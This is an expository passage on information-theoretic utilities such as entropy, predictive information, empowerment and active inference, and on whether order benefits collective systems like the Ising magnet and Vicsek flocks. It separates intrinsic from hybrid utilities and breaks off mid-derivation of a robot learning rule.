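# Information-theoretic measures of the benefit of order in collective systems: intrinsic and hybrid utilities

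## Order in groups of interacting agents and how it is measured

A collective system consists of many interacting components whose joint behaviour one can describe at the level of the group. Examples are a flock of starlings, an ant colony, a set of robots and the atoms of a magnet. Many such systems become ordered with nobody in charge. Each bird steers by its near neighbours, each atom responds to the atoms beside it, and a common direction appears across the flock or magnet. Physicists and biologists call this self-organisation, an increase in order that comes from local interactions, without outside direction. Romanczuk and Daniels (2022) note in *Phase Transitions and Criticality in the Collective Behavior of Animals* that the term fits animals imperfectly, because animals differ from one another and some groups have ranks. But a leader who persistently determines everything is rare.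 Even baboon troops, which have strong hierarchies, decide when to move by a consensus that has little to do with rank.

Researchers in several programmes have proposed utilities, measured in bits, to describe what a flock or a magnet gains by becoming ordered, and whether the group or its members gain it. A utility is a quantity that a system or an agent gains, and so may be driven to maximise. Some of these utilities are intrinsic, meaning that they involve no outside task or preference, and others are hybrid, meaning that they also include an outside target. Both kinds use the same few quantities from information theory.

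### Bits, with coins

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a variable $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47, and a two-headed coin has none. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wanted a measure of uncertainty that changes smoothly with the probabilities, grows with the number of equally likely outcomes, and gives the same total when one splits a choice into stages. *An Information-Theoretic Primer on Complexity, Self-Organisation and Emergence*, by Prokopenko, Boschetti and Ryan, recounts his proof that the entropy formula is the only one that meets these requirements, up to the choice of unit.

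Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about $Y$ for someone who already knows $X$:

$$H(Y|X) = -\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2 p(y|x).$$

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a friend calls out the result, getting one call in ten wrong. A person who has seen the coin still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about what the friend will call.

Mutual information is the difference between the two:

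$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X).$$

The friend's call carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the coin. A friend who guesses at random conveys nothing, and neither does a friend who shouts "heads" every time. The constant calls are perfectly predictable, but their entropy $H(Y)$ is zero, so the mutual information is also zero. Prokopenko and colleagues describe mutual information as the receiver's diversity minus its equivocation about the source, so a high value requires high diversity and low equivocation. Mutual information is also symmetric, meaning it has the same value in both directions, so a high value between two birds doesn't show which one is following the other.

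The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The divergence measures the loss from assuming $q$ when the truth is $p$. Mistaking the nine-in-ten coin for a fair one loses 0.53 bits per toss, and the reverse mistake loses 0.74. The divergence therefore depends on which distribution comes first, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

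Channel capacity is the most that could get through from $X$ to $Y$, over every way of choosing $X$:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

Capacity is the most information a channel could carry, whereas mutual information measures how much it does carry. If the first person places the coin deliberately instead of tossing it, and the friend reads it without error, the capacity is 1 bit, even if the first person always places heads and so sends no information. If one reading in ten is wrong, the capacity drops to 0.53 bits, and if the friend says "heads" regardless of the coin, it is zero.

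### The perception-action loop

Applying these quantities to an agent requires specifying which variables they connect. The usual scheme is the perception-action loop, in which the world affects sensors, sensors affect actions, and actions affect the world. Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, write it with four variables at each time step $t$. The state of the world $W_t$ sets the sensor value $S_t$, which together with the previous memory $M_{t-1}$ sets the current memory $M_t$. Memory sets the action $A_t$, which together with $W_t$ sets the next state of the world, $W_{t+1}$. Each link is a conditional probability, so any of them can be noisy. The simplest agents have no memory, and the sensor value sets the action directly.

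An agent's policy is the link from memory to action, or from sensor to action if the agent has no memory. It is the only link that learning or choice could alter. The links from world to sensor and from action to world belong to the agent's body, and they limit what the agent can explore, do and learn under any policy. For example, a robot that cannot sense where a box is can push it but receives no information about having done so. Utilities of this kind are calculated from the sensor's readings, so the same behaviour in the same world can score differently if the sensor changes.

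### A magnet and a flock

Two models recur throughout this literature. The first is the two-dimensional Ising model of a magnet. Each site of a square lattice carries a spin $\sigma_i$, either +1 (up) or −1 (down), and interacts with its four nearest neighbours. The energy of a site is

$$E_i = -J\sum_{j}\sigma_i\sigma_j,$$

where the sum runs over those neighbours and $J$ is the coupling strength. A spin that agrees with its neighbours has low energy, the more so the larger $J$ is. At each step of a simulation the computer picks a site at random and works out the energy change $\Delta E = 2J\sigma_i\sum_j\sigma_j$ that a flip would bring. Under one standard rule, Glauber dynamics, it then flips the spin with probability $1/(1+e^{\Delta E})$, with the temperature fixed at 1. Under the other, Metropolis dynamics, the probability is $e^{-\Delta E}$, or 1 if the flip would lower the energy.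 Both rules lead to the same equilibrium, but the spins move differently along the way. With no coupling at all, a Glauber spin flips on half of its turns and a Metropolis spin on every one.

Chen and Prokopenko map the perception-action loop onto this lattice. The world is the average spin, the sensor is the site's own energy, and the action is to flip or to stay. If at least three of the four neighbours agree, a flip reverses the sign of the site's energy, and the channel from action to next sensor value has a capacity of 1 bit. If the neighbours split two against two, the energy is zero for either spin, so flipping does not change the sensor value and the capacity is zero. A spin is an agent only in a loose sense, since its "decision" is a random draw by a fixed rule. The mapping provides a system whose physics is known exactly and on which one can compute and compare very different utilities.

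The coupling strength $J$ is the control parameter here, an adjustable quantity that sets how ordered the system becomes. The order parameter is a number that is near zero in the disordered state and large in the ordered one, and for the Ising model it is the magnetisation, the size of the average spin. On an infinite lattice the magnetisation stays at zero as $J$ rises to

$$J_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.4407$$

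and then climbs continuously. $J_c$ is the critical point, the value at which a continuous change from disorder to order occurs. Several things happen there together. The correlation length, the distance over which a fluctuation at one site goes along with fluctuations elsewhere, grows without limit. So does the susceptibility, the response of the magnetisation to a small outside field. Patches of agreeing spins come in all sizes, with no typical one.

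Strictly speaking, a phase transition exists only in an infinite system. Romanczuk and Daniels put a typical animal group at 10 to 1,000 members, compared with about $10^{23}$ particles in a lump of matter. They think the idea still applies to such groups. In a finite system, sensitivity and correlation length don't become infinite, but they still peak near a "quasi-critical" point. However, Romanczuk and Daniels distrust inferring exact scaling laws from small groups of animals.

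The second model is the flock of Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, from 1995. Particles move on a plane at constant speed. At each time step every particle takes the average heading of all particles within a fixed radius, itself included, plus a random angle between $-\eta/2$ and $\eta/2$. The noise $\eta$ plays the part of temperature and is the usual control parameter, although one can also vary the density. The order parameter is the average velocity of the flock divided by the common speed,

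$$v_a = \frac{1}{Nv}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{v}_i\right|,$$

which is near 0 when the $N$ particles head in random directions and near 1 when they all travel together. More noise means less order, so this control parameter runs the opposite way from $J$.

Flocking in the model of Vicsek and colleagues begins with a discontinuous transition, though this took a decade to show, according to *From Phase to Micro-Phase Separation in Flocking Models* (Solon, Chaté and Tailleur, 2014). In simulations with 40 to 10,000 particles, Vicsek and colleagues saw the order parameter rise smoothly as the noise fell and concluded that the transition was continuous, like a magnet's. They put the critical noise at about 2.9 for a density of 0.4, on a scale where complete randomness is $2\pi$. Solon and colleagues instead compare the transition to a gas condensing into a liquid. As density rises or noise falls,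 dense bands of aligned particles appear suddenly and travel through a sparse, disordered background. A uniformly ordered flock forms only after a second transition. They also found hysteresis, with the bands appearing at one density as density rises and vanishing at a lower one as it falls. In this picture, the true critical point is at infinite density.

Duan, Chaté and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Diagram of the Two-Dimensional Vicsek Model*, simulated far larger systems than earlier studies and found that the region where bands form has two parts. In one of them, large ordered domains coexist with crossing bands. They also mapped where the uniform flock is only metastable. There, a large enough clump of particles moving in a different direction from the rest grows until it breaks up the common motion.

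Small simulations still produce the smooth curve seen in 1995. *Phase Transition of Hard Disk Systems with Vicsek-type Interactions* (2026) reports one for closely packed disks in a system too small to show the jump. For a while researchers hoped that the transition would be continuous in flocks where each bird attends to a fixed number of neighbours, as starlings seem to, but Romanczuk and Daniels cite newer work that finds bands there too. So although the term "critical point" is exact for the Ising lattice, for a flock it is best read as shorthand for the narrow range of noise in which a flock of realistic size changes fastest.

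### Why low entropy cannot be the benefit

Even if becoming ordered means losing entropy, low entropy is a poor measure of the gain, as the Ising lattice shows. In a 50 by 50 lattice with no coupling, all $2^{2500}$ configurations are equally likely and the entropy is 2,500 bits. With very strong coupling, two configurations, all up and all down, have nearly all the probability, and the entropy is 1 bit. If low entropy were the gain, the strongly coupled lattice would be the best one possible.

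At $J = 2$ the lattice is also frozen. Under Glauber dynamics, a spin whose four neighbours all agree with it flips about once in nine million turns, compared with about once in 35 at the critical coupling. Its sensor value therefore hardly ever changes. Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either variable, so a sensor that always shows the same value carries no information about the neighbours, the past or anything else. In the uncoupled lattice, the spins have maximum entropy but carry no information about one another. Prokopenko and colleagues note more generally that a process with constant output can be as trivial as one with random output.

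Romanczuk and Daniels describe the same pattern in animal groups. A group is unresponsive to events both when interactions are very weak, because its response is just the sum of what its members would have done alone, and when interactions are very strong, because the prevailing order is too hard to shift.

Order does have uses, though, some of them well past the critical point. A bee swarm that must settle on one nest site benefits from strong hysteresis, which keeps it from dividing between two similar sites. A group exactly at a continuous transition would keep drifting between the options. The value of the swarm's agreement depends on the quality of the nest, but entropy is just as low when all the bees agree on a bad one. A workable utility therefore has to count something besides the amount of order, such as what the order allows members to predict or the resources used to produce it.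 Such a utility may still favour strong coupling if it counts a spin's possible behaviour rather than its actual behaviour.

### How systems become critical, and why it would pay

The critical point lies between the frozen lattice and the random one, and much of the interest in collective systems comes from reports that flocks, ant colonies and brains are near it. A magnet reaches this point because someone adjusts its temperature, whereas a flock would have to reach it without outside adjustment.

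The best-known account of how a system could reach a critical state unaided is self-organised criticality, which Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed in 1987 with a model of a sandpile. Creutz's *Self-organized criticality* describes the model as a lattice with a whole number of grains at each site. A site with too many grains topples onto its neighbours, which may then topple too. Because grains arrive slowly and avalanches finish quickly, the pile stays in a critical state, with avalanches of every size.

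The starting state has little effect on whether the pile becomes critical. According to the textbook *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008), criticality can be relevant to biology only if systems reach it from a wide range of starting states. The book also notes that the mechanism breaks down if grains have even a small chance of vanishing inside the pile.

Some claims about self-organised criticality have also been too broad. In *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality*, Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues (2015) distinguish the core proposal, that some systems tune themselves to a phase transition, from claims that self-organised criticality causes every fractal or every power law in nature. They say these broader claims have long been known to be wrong. After 25 years, the only unambiguous support they could point to for the core proposal was computational.

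Animals face an extra difficulty in controlling criticality because it is a property of the whole group, and each member perceives only its surroundings. Schooling fish seem to have some control through how closely they swim. Romanczuk and Daniels report that when fish perceive a higher risk of predators, the change in density affects how readily an alarm spreads far more than any change in how easily each fish startles. In the simulations of *Emergent Macro-Criticality from Micro-Critical Agents* (2026), agents with near-critical internal dynamics did not necessarily form a near-critical group. The pattern of connections mattered a great deal, and agents slightly below their own critical point formed a near-critical group over a wider range of conditions.

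A system that looks critical may not need an explanation of this sort in the first place. In *Emergence of criticality in models of real neurons*, Carcamo and Lynn (2026) fitted an Ising model to each of 146 recordings of mouse brains, with roughly 1,000 to 10,000 neurons per recording. In their version of the model, every neuron interacts equally with every other. The recordings differed widely in average activity, and by nearly two orders of magnitude in the strength of their correlations, yet all the fitted models were close to a phase transition.

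Near a transition, a small change in the model's parameters produces a large change in the measured statistics. Fitting a model to data reverses this relationship, so very different measurements give parameters in a small region near the transition, and this region shrinks as the number of neurons grows. Criticality isn't purely an artefact, because the models moved away from the transition when Carcamo and Lynn shuffled the data to destroy the correlations. But a near-critical fit to a large correlated system is weak evidence that anything tuned the system to criticality.

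Self-organised criticality may explain how a system comes to be near a critical point, but, as Chen and Prokopenko argue, it does not explain why being there would be beneficial. A sandpile, for example, gains nothing from its avalanches. The benefits usually proposed are sensitivity, fast transmission over long distances and long memory, but each has a drawback. At the critical point, a single startled fish has the greatest influence on the school. This is useful if there is a pike but wasteful if there is only a shadow, so in safe waters a school does better at some distance from the transition. Slow collective dynamics give a group time to average out noisy information, but they also delay its decision.

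*Chemotactic aggregation as cue-mediated adaptation toward Nash equilibrium* (2026) still describes the functional significance of criticality as controversial. It studies a model population in which efficiency peaks at the onset of clustering. Chen and Prokopenko explain the significance of criticality in terms of thermodynamic efficiency, the reduction in entropy per unit of work. *Thermodynamic efficiency of self-organisation in nonequilibrium steady states* (2026) extends this measure to a system under constant driving.

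Any claim that order is beneficial must specify who benefits. Romanczuk and Daniels describe a simulation by Pascal Klamser and Romanczuk in which a predator attacks a flock of prey. The flock as a whole does best at its critical point, where information spreads best and the risk of being caught is lowest. But natural selection acts mostly on individuals, and it is also there that small differences between individuals most affect who gets eaten. The critical point is the least evolutionarily stable state in the model. Selection drives the prey away from it, deep into the ordered state, where the flock is worse at avoiding the predator.

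## When a utility is intrinsic and when it is hybrid

In the predator simulation, the gain was obvious because a predator either catches a given animal or does not. A magnet or a robot without a task has no comparable outcome. One could choose a task for each system, but comparisons between them would then depend on those choices. Universal utilities are meant to avoid this problem by using one formula, measured in bits, for anything that has sensors and actions.

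### The case for a single formula

Chen and Prokopenko describe intrinsic utilities as universal and domain-invariant, which is useful in robotics. A reward for walking takes work to write and is useless for a robot arm, but predictive information, the mutual information between past and future sensor values, can be used for both without rewriting.

Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, point out that utilities computed from the perception-action loop alone are still sensitive to the agent's body. Legs and wheels link actions to sensors differently, so the same formula can lead to different behaviour. An agent that maximises predictive information also discovers regularities in how its body and surroundings behave. Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013), in *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, hope that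 it can later use these regularities for whatever task comes along.

The argument is stronger for flocks and colonies because nobody assigns their members a task. Anyone who explains flocking by a task must also explain where that task came from.

The formal support for universality comes from another way of writing mutual information, which is equivalent to the difference of entropies:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

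The values $x$ and $y$ appear here only as labels on probabilities. If we relabel the values of $X$ with a one-to-one function $f$, then $f(x)$ occurs exactly as often as $x$ did, so every term of the sum stays the same and $I(f(X);Y) = I(X;Y)$. Switching a thermometer from Celsius to Fahrenheit or shuffling the wires from a camera therefore doesn't change the mutual information, as long as distinct readings remain distinct. Entropy and channel capacity have the same property.

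An ordinary reward depends on how sensor readings are labeled. If a robot earns reward when its battery sensor reads "full" and someone swaps the labels "full" and "empty", the robot will run its battery down.

The invariance fails when a function merges states. Mutual information can then fall but never rise, and the size of the fall depends on which states are merged. For example, a beacon flashes red, green, blue and yellow in a fixed cycle. If a sensor distinguishes all four colours, each reading carries 2 bits about the next. If it merges red with blue, and green with yellow, it alternates between two readings, and each carries 1 bit about the next. If it instead merges red with green, and blue with yellow, both readings are equally likely to come next whatever the current one is, so the current reading carries no information about the next.

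On the Ising lattice, the choice of sensor can determine whether a utility favours order. In Chen and Prokopenko's mapping, a spin senses its own energy, so it can't detect its own flip when its neighbours are split two against two. With no coupling, such ties occur 6 times in 16, so the average capacity from action to next sensor value is 0.625 bits. Strong coupling makes ties rare, and the average rises towards 1 bit.

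If each spin instead senses its own direction, every flip is detectable, the capacity is 1 bit at every coupling strength, and the preference for order disappears. If each spin senses only the size of its energy, no flip is detectable and the capacity is zero at any coupling strength. So even with a universal formula, someone, or evolution, still has to choose the sensor.

### Two definitions and an older one

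Chen and Prokopenko call a utility hybrid if its formula includes an extrinsic target or preference, and intrinsic otherwise. Their main example of a hybrid is active inference, in which an agent's model of the world also encodes the outcomes the agent prefers.

Zahedi and colleagues require an intrinsic reward to be independent of any task and to use only variables that the agent can access, namely its sensor values, actuator signals and controller state. An extrinsic reward generally depends on a task and may use any variable, including the state of the world. They count the robot's body as part of the world, so the true angle of a knee joint is extrinsic unless a sensor measures it.

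Both definitions come from a distinction in psychology. Richard Ryan and Edward Deci called an activity intrinsically motivated if a person does it for its inherent satisfaction and not for some separable result. In *What is intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) argued that the psychologists' accounts are not operational, and sometimes not even consistent, when put into a computational framework, and offered a typology of computational measures instead.

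In a follow-up, *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan sort these measures into three classes. Knowledge-based measures compare what a robot predicts with what it senses, competence-based measures compare the goals it sets itself with what it achieves, and morphological measures describe relations among its sensor and motor channels without using anything it has learned. Predictive information computed directly from sensor readings seems to fit best in the morphological class.

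The follow-up also distinguishes "intrinsic" from "internal". A child who does homework to get a dream job years later has an internal motive, since nobody is applying pressure, but the motive is still extrinsic because the homework is a means to something else. Oudeyer and Kaplan avoid deciding what counts as a means by drawing on the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who observed in the 1960s that novelty, surprise and complexity all depend on comparing stimuli with one another. Under the resulting definition, a motivation is intrinsic if it depends mainly on such comparisons and not on what the stimuli mean. Seeking surprise from any source is intrinsic, but seeking food to keep up one's energy isn't, because it requires knowing which channel measures energy.

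Relabelling the sensor values tests this definition mathematically. If a utility does not depend on what those values mean, it must stay the same under any one-to-one relabelling. Mutual information meets this condition, but the battery reward does not, even though the robot can read its own battery. Access to a sensor value is therefore not enough to make a utility intrinsic.

### Hard cases

Thermodynamic efficiency, the reduction in entropy per unit of work, is defined without reference to a task. It also passes the relabelling test, because it depends on the probabilities of configurations and not on their names. Chen and Prokopenko therefore treat it as intrinsic. But the entropy is that of the whole lattice, and each spin interacts with only four neighbours. Calculating the efficiency also requires comparing the lattice at slightly different coupling strengths, which no single spin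 can do. The efficiency is therefore not intrinsic to any member under the access condition of Zahedi and colleagues.

One can reply that the lattice itself benefits and that its configuration is internal to it. This fits Chen and Prokopenko's broad notion of an intrinsic utility as a benefit that a system gets from its own organisation. But the reply doesn't explain how the members, which make the adjustments, could respond to a quantity that none of them can detect. Selection between whole groups might respond to it, as might an engineer tuning a robot swarm, but a bird that steers by its neighbours has no direct way to do so.

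The active-inference measure that Chen and Prokopenko compute on the lattice has a similar problem, because it uses the average spin of all 2,500 sites. In standard active inference, an agent works with its own beliefs about the world. In Biehl and colleagues' formalism, an intrinsic motivation can likewise depend only on what the agent currently predicts about the consequences of its actions. An agent with a model of its surroundings could therefore meet the access condition, but a spin without one could not.

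Hand-picking a sensor raises a different difficulty, because the choice can favour particular behaviour even when the formula specifies no task. Oudeyer and Kaplan allow a channel to be anything from the brightness of a pixel to the presence of a face, and they allow a measure to use only some of a robot's channels. If a designer computes predictive information on the face channel alone, a robot that maximises it has to spend its time around people.

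However, this hidden target is weaker than a reward, because a sensor lets the designer choose which quantity matters but not which value of it is good. Swapping the labels "face" and "no face" leaves the utility unchanged, so a face that is always present scores zero, the same as a face that never appears. Faces that come and go in a regular pattern score highest.

Zahedi and colleagues meet both difficulties in a robot experiment in which a controller must swing a pole upright on a moving cart and balance it there. The controller receives the full state of the system, which consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The external reward depends only on position and angle, so the controller has access to everything that determines it. They concede that the separation into internal and external is artificial in this case. Only task-independence still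 separates the two rewards. They compute the intrinsic reward from the pole's angle alone, after merging states by sorting the angles into bins.

In active inference, the hard case is an agent with a flat preference, which treats every sensor value as equally desirable. Biehl and colleagues describe the usual expected free energy as having two main parts. One is the uncertainty that would remain about sensor values $S$ for someone who knew the state of the world $W$. The other is the divergence of the expected sensor values from an externally specified distribution. If there are $n$ possible sensor values and the specified distribution is flat, the divergence is $\log_2 n - H(S)$, and the two parts add up to

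$$H(S|W) + \log_2 n - H(S) = \log_2 n - I(S;W).$$

Minimising this quantity maximises the information that the sensor carries about the world. No outcome is better than any other, so the target is only the list of possible sensor values.

Flattening the preference and deleting it produce different utilities. Biehl and colleagues mostly set the preference term aside, and Chen and Prokopenko follow them, which leaves only $H(S|W)$ to minimise. On a frozen lattice, where the sensor always shows the same value, $H(S|W)$ is zero, the best possible score, but $I(S;W)$ is also zero, the worst possible score for an agent with a flat preference. Both versions seem equally free of outside goals, but they score a frozen system in opposite ways, so it matters which one a claim about "intrinsic" active inference refers to.

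### Three ways to add a target

The simplest way is to add a task reward $R$ to an intrinsic utility $I$ with a weight $\lambda$:

$$U = R + \lambda I.$$

Zahedi and colleagues justify the sum by noting that external rewards are often already sums, for example with one term for speed and another for saving energy. The weight sets how much reward each bit counts for, and information theory does not determine its value. To make the scales comparable, Zahedi and colleagues divide the intrinsic term by its theoretical maximum before adding it. They also describe earlier work by Prokopenko and others on a snake-like robot, in which predictive information was part of the score that guided artificial evolution.

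An alternative is to multiply the two quantities, which makes the result zero if either is zero. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) instead multiplies a target distribution over what an agent might sense by $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is the task reward for sensing $x$. Because the objective uses the logarithm of the target, the reward becomes an added term.

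A designer can also specify a preferred distribution of outcomes, as in active inference. Such a distribution can favour variety, which a reward for one outcome can't. Suppose the preferred distribution has a robot spend nine days in ten at its charging dock and one day elsewhere. A robot that minimises the divergence from this distribution will split its time that way, because staying at the dock every day would give a divergence of 0.15 bits. A robot that maximises the preferred probability of whatever it senses will never leave the dock, because the dock has the higher preferred probability every day. Hafner and colleagues see this as a difference between their approach, which matches the distribution, and active inference, which in their reading maximises the probability.

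The third way is to leave the agent's utility unchanged and judge its results by an external measure, fitness in an environment. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis describe a search for the reward function that gives a learning agent the highest expected fitness across a range of environments. In their example, an agent lives on a 6 by 6 grid with boxes in any two of the four corners. A closed box always contains food, but the food escapes unless the agent eats it in the step after opening the box. Fitness is the number of meals the agent eats in its lifetime.

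Barto and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and on the state of each box. They designed the experiment to show how a reward for playing with boxes can emerge even though opening a box adds nothing to fitness by itself. The agent learns from its own reward and never sees the fitness function. The search keeps the reward functions that lead to meals.

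An animal could likewise have a purely intrinsic utility that selection preserved because it led to food, even though the utility itself makes no reference to food. Chen and Prokopenko's lattice experiment has no such separate selection pressure, since they ask which coupling strength would evolve if each utility were itself the fitness function. In a real flock, fitness is survival and reproduction, so a utility can persist only if it tends to promote them or at least does them little harm.

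### Objectives as closeness to a target

Hafner and colleagues go further and write many of these objectives, with and without a task, in a single form. Let $x$ be everything an agent senses and $z$ the remaining variables, such as its actions or its beliefs. The agent acts and learns so as to bring the actual distribution $p(x,z)$ close to a target distribution $\tau(x,z)$. The divergence between them splits into two parts:

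$$D\big(p(x,z)\,\|\,\tau(x,z)\big) = \mathbb{E}\,D\big(p(x|z)\,\|\,\tau(x)\big) - \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{\tau(z|x)}{p(z)}\right].$$

The first part is the gap between what the agent senses and what it would sense under the target. The second is at most the mutual information between $x$ and $z$, and equals it when the target captures how the two are related. Because the second part is subtracted, reducing the divergence tends to increase the mutual information.

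The kind of information the agent seeks depends on $z$. If $z$ stands for the parameters of its world model, the agent seeks observations that help it learn about the world. If $z$ stands for its actions, it seeks influence over what it will sense, which is a form of empowerment. If actions and sensor values are independent under the target, the information term disappears, leaving a standard kind of reinforcement learning that maximises reward while keeping actions varied.

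*Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) shows that the joint divergence is never smaller than the divergence for sensor values alone. An agent that makes the joint divergence small must therefore also be close to its preferred outcomes, so it can't ignore them in order to seek information.

The unification doesn't cover every utility in its original form. Empowerment originally measured potential influence, the most information that an agent's actions could carry. Hafner and colleagues recover realised influence, the information that its actions do carry under its actual policy. A spin in a frozen lattice has nearly maximal potential influence but almost no realised influence. The unification also leaves out thermodynamic efficiency, a ratio of entropy to work that has no obvious place in the scheme.

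A more basic worry is that the form excludes nothing. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that it can describe any system that has settled down, if one takes whatever the system does as its target. It is then true of every flock, ordered or not, that it minimises its divergence from a target, and saying so is informative only if one fixes the target before looking at the behaviour. The framework offers a way to compare objectives, and the paper reports no experiments.

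### Whether the difference is one of kind

Hafner and colleagues arrange objectives on a spectrum from narrow, task-specific rewards to general ones in which the target is a flexible model of the world. They suggest that task rewards become optional at the general end. But a world model still implies preferences, because the agent settles where it can learn to predict what it senses. A designer who chooses what the model can represent therefore also influences where the agent ends up.

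Barto and colleagues reject a sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward for a different reason. They say rewards differ in how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to evolutionary success. Eating contributes directly, while play contributes through a long and complicated chain of effects. They also deny that extrinsic rewards come from outside the agent, since brains generate all their own reward signals.

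This is a good argument about where motives come from, but it does not show that there is a continuum between intrinsic and hybrid formulas. Once the sensor is fixed, the relabelling test gives a yes or no answer. The uniform distribution is the only preferred distribution that is unchanged by every relabelling, so any other choice introduces a target.

Beyond that point the difference is one of degree, and the divergence of the preferred distribution from the flat one can measure how specific the target is. With four possible outcomes, this divergence is 0 bits for a flat preference, 0.64 bits for a preference of 70% for one outcome and 10% for each of the others, and 2 bits for a preference that allows only one outcome. One can put a reward on the same scale by converting it into a distribution with the exponential that Hafner and colleagues use.

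The scale does not reflect the choice of sensor or whether any member of the group could compute the utility. A spin that senses its energy and a spin that senses its direction both have 0 bits of target, yet empowerment is highest at strong coupling for the first and does not depend on coupling for the second. The optimal amount of order can therefore differ between intrinsic utilities even before anyone adds a goal.

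## Predictive information as a utility

Written as a difference of entropies, predictive information is

$$I(S_{\text{past}};S_{\text{future}}) = H(S_{\text{future}}) - H(S_{\text{future}}\,|\,S_{\text{past}}).$$

The first term is large when the sensor's future values vary widely, and the second is small when its past values determine them. A high score therefore requires readings that are both varied and predictable. Zahedi and colleagues call the first term diversity and the second compliance, because an agent can make its readings predictable only by acting in keeping with what its body and surroundings allow. Chen and Prokopenko classify the measure as purely intrinsic and include it in their comparison on the Ising lattice.

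### From a measure to a motive

In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby argue that information about the past is useful to an animal only if it also carries information about the future. An animal acts some time after it senses, so its action has to suit the world at that later moment.

Most information is of this useless kind. Let $H(T)$ be the entropy of a record of length $T$. The information that a record of length $T$ carries about the next stretch, of length $T'$, is

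$$I(T,T') = H(T) + H(T') - H(T+T').$$

For long records, $H(T)$ consists of a part proportional to $T$ and a remainder that grows more slowly. The proportional parts cancel in the formula, so only the remainder contributes to the predictive information. For example, a record of 1,000 fair coin tosses contains 1,000 bits, but none of them helps predict the next toss. Physicists had already studied this remainder in the 1980s under the names "excess entropy" and "effective measure complexity".

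Bialek and colleagues illustrate the point with three simulated chains of a billion spins each. In the first, all neighbouring spins interact with the same strength. Only the last spin helps predict the next, so the remainder stays constant at any length. In the second, the strength changes at random every 400,000 spins. A reader can gradually work out the current strength, and the remainder grows as the logarithm of the length. The third chain also has interactions over long distances, so there are many strengths to learn, and the remainder grows faster, as a power of the length. The total entropy grows in proportion to length in all three chains and shows no qualitative difference between them. Bialek and colleagues argue that the growing part of predictive information is the only measure of complexity that meets a few simple requirements, much as Shannon had argued for entropy.

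This is a strong case for using predictive information to describe a process, and for an animal keeping the predictive part of what it senses. It does not yet justify acting to increase the predictive information in one's own sensor readings, since an observer can value good weather forecasts without wanting the weather to become more predictable.

Nihat Ay, Ralf Der, Georg Martius and Keyan Zahedi used predictive information as a utility for robots. They expected a robot that maximises it to try a wide range of movements without moving at random. They compared this to babbling, which teaches an infant what its body can do before the infant has any use for the skill.

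### A sensor with two states

A robot can't collect its entire past and future, so the robot studies mostly use a one-step form, $I(S_t;S_{t+1})$. This is the entropy of the next reading minus the uncertainty that remains about it once the current reading is known.

Suppose a sensor has two states, spends equal time in each, and switches with probability $q$ at every step. The entropy of the next reading is 1 bit. For someone who knows the current reading, the remaining uncertainty is that of a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. Writing $H(q)$ for the entropy of such a coin, the predictive information is

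$$I = 1 - H(q).$$

The predictive information is zero at $q = 0.5$, because the next reading is independent of the current one. It is 0.53 bits at both $q = 0.1$ and $q = 0.9$, since a sensor that nearly always switches is as predictable as one that nearly always stays in the same state. It is also zero for a sensor frozen in one state, because the entropy of the next reading is zero.

However, the score is still close to its maximum when the sensor has almost frozen, and it drops to zero only if switching stops altogether. At $q = 0.001$, the sensor changes once every thousand steps on average, and its predictive information is 0.99 bits. A robot that recorded this sensor for a few hundred steps would usually see a single value and calculate a score of zero.

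The next reading here depends only on the current one. According to *Complexity Through Nonextensivity*, predictive information for such processes can never exceed the entropy of a single reading, and any uncertainty in the transitions reduces it. A two-state sensor reaches its maximum of 1 bit at $q = 1$, when it alternates forever. The most obvious objection to predictive information as a utility is that a regular cycle, such as a blinking light, can get a perfect score while achieving nothing.

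Defenders of predictive information can reply that they meant it only to prepare a robot for later tasks, not to reward achievement. Whether it helps with those tasks can be tested, and the evidence so far is discouraging, since Zahedi and colleagues do not generally recommend adding one-step predictive information to a task reward.

The one-step form also misses any pattern that takes more than one reading to recognise. For example, the four-colour beacon has a one-step score of zero when seen through a sensor that merges red with green and blue with yellow, although its readings repeat the sequence A, A, B, B. Two successive readings determine the beacon's place in its cycle and so all later readings, which makes the full predictive information 2 bits. In an earlier robot study, *Higher coordination with less control*, Zahedi, Ay and Der (2009) concede that the one-step value will not come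 close to the full one for a real body, but they use it because it had worked in previous experiments.

### Following the gradient

Zahedi and colleagues turn the one-step form into a learning rule. The policy is a table $\alpha(a|s)$ of the probability of each action $a$ at each sensor value $s$. The robot cannot observe how its actions affect its sensor readings, so it keeps running tallies of the frequency $p(s)$ of each sensor value and of a world model $\delta(s'|s,a)$, the frequency with which $s'$ follows when the robot takes action $a$ at $s$. These two tallies and the policy are enough to calculate the predictive information.

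The gradient is the direction in which a small change of policy raises the score fastest. To find it, the robot calculates for every action

$$F(s,a) = p(s)\sum_{s'}\delta(s'|s,a)\log_2\frac{p(s'|s)}{p(s')}.$$

The logarithm is positive for readings that are more likely after $s$ than they are in general, so an action that tends to produce such readings gets a high $F$. At step $n$ the robot then changes its policy by

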